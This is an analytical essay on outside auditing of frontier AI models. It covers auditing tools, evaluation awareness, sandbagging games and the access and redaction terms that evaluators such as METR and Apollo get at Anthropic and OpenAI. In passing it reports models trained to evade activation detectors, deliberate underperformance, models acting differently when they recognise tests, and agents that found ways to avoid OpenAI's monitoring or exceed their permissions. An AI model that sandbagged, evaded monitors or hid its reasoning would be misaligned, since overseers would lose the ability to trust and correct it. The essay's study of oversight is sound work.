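The tools may also produce false evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, another unofficial summary of the same report, describes a tool that turns activations into written summaries and warns that some of their content may be made up. Anthropic therefore looked for concepts that came up consistently. An outside team with the same access could check whether that was enough.

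Apollo Research claims that training is less likely to suppress signals in a model's activations than signs in its output. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade white-box detectors. A company that used a detector's results to train its model could make the detector useless, even unintentionally.

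Black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*, but this need not contradict Apollo Research. The models in that study showed their planted behaviours during tests, and nobody had trained them to behave better when they recognised a test. The results show that current white-box tools often help an AI auditor less than good black-box tools do, but not that black-box tools would work on a model that adapted to the test.

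Still, Apollo Research's evidence is too narrow to support its advice that evaluators assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 figures come from one model and one kind of misconduct. Awareness may also distort tests of skill less, because a model can't pass them without the skill. It is most damaging when evaluators want to take a low score or good behaviour as reassurance.

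### Planted and natural behaviour

Almost all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. An auditor with white-box tools may detect those traces, but a tendency that developed gradually over long training might not leave such distinct ones.

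Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than ones that arise by accident. In the sandbagging games, the red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models could underperform without planning it in their chain of thought. A model that developed the same behaviour by accident might reveal it there, but the behaviour might also resist fine-tuning better than the planted versions did.

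In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by changing details of the prompt and observing the effects. They then asked AI agents to predict these effects. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The paper also notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help them find natural ones.

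## What outside evaluators are granted: public records and agreements

In an experiment, the researchers decide what the auditors can see and how long they have, but a company sets these terms for its own models. The public learns the terms only if the company or the evaluator discloses them. Until the autumn of 2026, most disclosures concerned short tests before a model's release. Then Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements that let outside evaluators work inside the companies for weeks or months.

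### What eight companies reported

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies' treatment of outside evaluators with the requirements of the EU Code. It looked at one recent model from each company, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

Three companies gave a figure for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five weeks, and xAI more than five weeks. The Institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

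The longest access periods are the hardest to check. OpenAI named nine outside groups that tested GPT-5, including METR, whose own report also gives three weeks. Google DeepMind and xAI named none, so readers cannot ask their evaluators whether the figures are right or whether most of them had much less time than the maximum.

More time did not bring evaluators deeper access. The deepest access any company reported giving an evaluator was to a version of the model without safety training or filters, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL1, the lowest of their three levels. Google DeepMind switched off only the filters.

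OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. This is a small concession, because any customer can test a released model. Results from before the release fell under an NDA, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators, collected their raw data, and had its own experts rate the severity of the results and write the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said that evaluators could publish freely after release, but the evaluator it named belongs to a government ministry.

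Under the EU Code, companies should also not store or analyse an evaluator's test prompts without the evaluator's permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they kept no record of these prompts, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. Evaluators cannot verify that the companies do this.

### How many days evaluators had

More detailed figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. The shortest testing period was three working days, which the UK AI Security Institute had for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The longest for a recent model was three weeks, which METR had for GPT-5.

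Most of the others lasted close to a week. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, then seven with GPT-4.5 and about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These figures show no steady trend towards longer tests.

METR's work on GPT-5 took about 15 business days and the UK institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6 took 3, compared with the 20 business days in the EU Code.

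Even these figures can overstate the time spent on testing. A US government team had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Organizations may also count days differently. OpenAI gave the length of METR's work on o3 as 15 days, while METR gave it as three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

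A short deadline can prevent an outside evaluator from giving a formal assessment. Twelve days before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received its first checkpoint. Apollo needed new experiments because of the model's remarks about being tested. It expected these to take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

The compilation includes only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so it cannot show what is normal in the industry. Short tests may be overrepresented, because evaluators often mention a deadline to explain the limits of their results. But a company that gives nobody access adds no figure, so the true minimum may be zero. The true maximum may be longer than three weeks, since Google DeepMind and xAI both told the Future of Life Institute that they had allowed more.

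### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

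Later that month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatory companies. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so a company could keep the pledge while giving them far less access than its own staff have.

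The companies and evaluators negotiated the details in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

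### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the tiered system for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced on 15 October. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly challenge them. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

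METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data protects customers' privacy, and excluding privileged information lets the company take confidential legal advice. But privilege could also keep important evidence from evaluators if, for instance, lawyers led an internal inquiry into an incident.

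Architecture is more directly relevant to safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who did not know about the design might trust the chain of thought too much.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank cannot choose or remove, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

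Anthropic also decides who moves up a tier. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. An evaluator who wants more freedom therefore has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic while it still controls what she can publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal mechanisms of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each receives only what its assessment needs.

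Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed investigation. Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning could reveal it.

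Apollo can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints and study training data, available reasoning text and the rewards the model received. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might make the company look bad.

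Transluce will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour after a model's main training. It will see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also bring some of its own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

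METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can test checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did and what the monitoring system flagged. It sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring system.

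Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It will use its software to monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. Goodfire may find problems that nobody else would, but a company that helps to fix a model is poorly placed to give the public an independent assessment of it.

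The table compares the three agreements whose terms are best known.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems open to them | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems and employees | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
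| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | One report under Transluce's control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, including the three excluded kinds of information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
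| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | – | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The agreements differ more in their grounds for redaction than in the right to publish. Because Anthropic has named its categories for redaction, METR can object that a particular redaction falls outside them. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

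The ban on publishing results about models that only employees use may be the most important restriction in the table. Anyone can test a released model to some extent, but outsiders have no other way to learn about an internal one. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee could act on a warning about an internal model, but the public would not know about the warning.

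Still, these terms are better than those that METR and Redwood Research accepted for a review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had been redacted.

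### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can publish the finding if the system's logs show a gap, but if there are no logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, readers may learn that Apollo could not report something, but not what the engineer said.

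The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and it is easier to hold a company to its formal statement than to an unnamed engineer's remark. But the rule is most restrictive on matters nobody wrote down, and filling those gaps is one of the main reasons to interview staff. It also lets the company under investigation decide whether some of the evidence against it becomes public.

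OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would therefore be unwise to approach Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally.

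### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have disclosed less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI. METR assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. This was more access than either Google or Meta had reported to the Future of Life Institute a few months earlier, when Google DeepMind described black-box access and Meta's outside testing did not appear in the record. But the assessment window lasted only one month, and a pilot does not oblige a company to give evaluators access again.

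The evidence for xAI is weaker still. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. xAI claims that an evaluator had more than five weeks with Grok 4, which is the longest period in the Future of Life Institute's comparison and one of the hardest to verify. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, but it sets no minimum access, so it does not show what an evaluator would receive.

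### METR's rules for itself and for companies

An evaluator that works with competing companies needs its own rules for protecting information. METR restricts information within its staff by level and codename, and its February 2026 policy also covers less obvious ways information can leak. Employees should not put sensitive information in calendar event names, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets on matters where they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

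METR's staff may use only public information when commenting on AI companies. An employee can say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communications, she should not say that no company is close to a certain capability, because listeners could infer what she had seen in unreleased models.

This rule makes it safer for companies to give METR access, but it also silences some of the best-informed potential critics. If a company publicly understated what its models could do, a METR employee who had tested them could not contradict the company in an interview. She would have to rely on METR's official report, which the company might be able to redact.

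METR also restricts which devices and programs its staff can use, monitors its systems for suspicious activity, and consults outside security experts. In May 2026, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR says the attempt failed. It treated this attack and the theft of its key two months earlier as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

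In return, METR asked companies in October to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

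Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to these terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. By going ahead anyway, METR gets evidence about OpenAI's largest training run that no outsider would otherwise have, but it also shows OpenAI that an evaluator will accept less than it asked for.

### Leaks to rivals and dependence on the companies

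The companies mainly fear that embedded evaluators could take a company's methods to a competitor. Reuters' sources said negotiators had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff had already accompanied two evaluators on site during OpenAI's summer review, and the evaluators' company-issued devices never left the building.

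Both proposals could reduce leaks, but they have drawbacks. Employees may be less candid about a problem if a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two companies at once would be manageable if it applied only to individuals, since METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose one company, and companies could sign agreements with the few experienced evaluators until none were left for others. Comparing companies' safety practices would also be harder if no evaluator had seen more than one company at a time.

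It is unclear how likely such leaks are. The two attacks on METR show that evaluators are targets, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either. The companies told their negotiating partners they feared that an evaluator would take a secret to a rival, and the attacks do not show that this would happen.

Evaluators have the opposite fear, that they will become too dependent on the companies they investigate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies have leverage over what evaluators report because they control access. METR and Redwood Research have given some direct evidence of this. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in.

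Money is another source of dependence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce also refuses payment for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

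Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator paid by the company has a financial interest in its goodwill even without shares. Anthropic recognises this problem and considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Donations let METR afford to lose a company as a partner, but it would then have no internal data from that company to evaluate. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. A rule barring companies from withdrawing access over an unwelcome report would address Chowdhury's concern more directly than any change in funding.

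### The dispute over Altman's pledge

OpenAI's November agreements drew criticism within days because Altman had promised employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack where OpenAI employees discuss their work.

Mother Jones argued that an assessment is not truly independent when the company has so much say over what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. But readers don't have to trust the magazine's judgement to accept its central claim about access, because Transluce itself says that the access it has is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

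OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her description fairly fits Apollo's access to training checkpoints, which customers and earlier outside testers rarely saw. But it does not answer the criticism, because an employee's access is not normally limited to a few agreed claims and a list of approved colleagues.

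Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He found it telling that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning that commitment. In his view, they plausibly satisfy the Accord, which requires much less.

The published terms support his conclusion that OpenAI had not kept the pledge by November, but they do not show that the company has abandoned it, because OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the terms.

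## Assessments made inside the companies: findings and redactions

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR completed several assessments that drew on AI companies' internal documents, models and staff. In the earliest, Anthropic removed a few passages from its own report and showed readers where they had been. In the latest, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

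A sabotage risk report explains why a company believes its model will not autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote its first, about Claude Opus 4, in the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2025) called it a pilot because Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which the company's safety policy would depend on such a report.

Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report and the version it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material METR saw, including a draft critique by an internal team at Anthropic, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 was below the threshold. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown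 the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch, but considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

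Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

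Reviewers need to judge whether a redaction is material separately from whether it is justified, because a company can have a good reason to withhold a fact on which its whole conclusion depends. In this case METR found only a few material redactions, which concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and the models just before and after it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. The final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods, and it added some details about Opus 4.1. It did not include the estimate itself, which METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold.

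The other redactions covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR also published the questions in its assurance checklist, which covered assumptions it expected its conclusions to depend on, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR's review also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. This improved the report, but because readers saw a version that METR had already helped to correct, they cannot tell from it how well Anthropic assesses risk without outside review.

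METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same criteria to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR thought the reason for the fifth should have read "public safety and operational security". It also believed Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

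METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its employees. METR also worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the alignment results. It wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident, which is evidence that an assessment before release would not have had.

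### Evidence that never entered the report

A redaction mark shows only that a company removed something it had written. Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the public text.

Anthropic's report described an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Readers know about both problems only because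 METR mentioned them in its review.

A report can also rely on private evidence without containing any redactions. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risks from automated research and development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on, so a count of redactions would make the section look more open than the Opus 4.6 report. Yet the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and another employee survey. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

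### Four companies and an approval rule

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR obtained information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. It also had the access to internal models and their unedited reasoning described above. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

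Under an approval rule, information stays private unless the company releases it, so the company doesn't have to find every secret in a finished text, as it would if it could only redact. This may have made it easier for four competitors to take part in the same exercise. But a report written after the approvals doesn't show where information was left out, so readers depend on METR to tell them what kind of evidence is missing.

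### Two separate inquiries at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out two inquiries at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so the inquiries are easy to confuse.

On 26 August, METR published what it called a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face break-in. A month earlier, it had outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they might need, according to METR's *Updates*. The investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced their report. Even when evaluators have the right to disclose a company's redactions, such disclosures do not show what the evaluators themselves left out for such reasons.

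The other inquiry tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, and METR and Redwood published a summary on 22 October. Each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several ways in which agents could avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the researchers had not verified the fixes.

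OpenAI's conditions were much tighter than Anthropic's for the sabotage reviews. They included escorts, company devices and a full 61-page report for OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood told readers that they could not disclose redactions to the public summary, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed something but not whether it did.

There is good reason to keep some of this report private, since instructions for evading a monitoring system would help an attacker until the flaws are fixed. But stating that OpenAI had removed a passage would not help anyone evade a monitor. METR was able to make such a statement about its GPT-5 evaluation a year earlier, and the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future work.

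### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether such a speed-up has begun.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) puts METR's staff time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with 6 for the pilot at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

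The passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* give the fullest account of METR's access (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of the computing power used in training, and historical data on how efficient Anthropic's training methods were. It also saw staff numbers, the amount of code that employees and agents produced, and spending on agents. It held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration.

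The interviews had a broad scope, agreed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share with METR.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one capability scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The result depends on which models the comparison includes.

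| Basis of the estimate | Current speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

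Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) traces the 1.7 figure to Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

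METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster and so could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but considered this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

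Employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. They came from informal polls on Slack, and an employee who finishes her tasks sooner may still have to wait for computing power or for colleagues. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helped researchers rather than doing research by itself.

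METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The estimate of past acceleration deserves more trust than this forecast, but it has weaknesses. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on research that requires judgement. Anthropic's earlier rate may also have been unusually low. However, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were biased towards finding it.

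### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it stated that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

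METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table or the surrounding text describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Some of these descriptions are vague because clearer ones would have revealed the redacted information. Anthropic also removed the detailed list of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. Readers can therefore use the table to see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but not to judge the quality of that evidence.

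The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can compare the estimate of past acceleration with the scores of public models. But thezvi points out that these scores alone also fit the view that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on newer models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and outsiders cannot test them.

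The conclusion about bottlenecks is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR was also least sure of this conclusion, and it is the one that matters most for what happens next.

METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were certain how to combine it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR also accepted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that the report does not achieve what it calls transparency about evidence. Cotra, a METR employee, had argued against this situation when she called for investigators to publish as much evidence as possible.

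Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

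His second reason is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. This is a convincing reason to withhold a training method or a research direction that worked unexpectedly well. It is a less convincing reason to withhold everything that bears on bottlenecks, because Anthropic had already let METR publish the conclusion that none was in sight. Withholding the rest leaves independent scientists without the means to test encouraging news that competitors already have.

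The commercial reason warrants more caution. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. METR's finding is a warning about risk, but an investor could also read it as evidence that the company's research is speeding up. Nothing suggests that this influenced METR, but it gives readers another reason to want to see the evidence themselves.

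Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report. They could then get a second opinion from other experts without publishing the report and giving competitors a roadmap. Those experts would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill for future access.

### A public report and its private version

Also on 5 November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject in its August risk report. METR had read both the public report and a private version. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

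Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but said it was less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

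Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. No redaction mark revealed this, because the company had replaced an uncertain statement with a more definite one instead of leaving a gap. METR noticed only because it had both versions, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the difference.

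Anthropic had also tried an internal check on the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. The check took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record". A model can search far more material in 24 minutes than a few visitors can read. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions, so the check cannot replace an outside review.

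### Whether the October terms applied

Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from the acceleration report seems to contradict the October agreement, which lets the company redact only narrowly defined categories of information.

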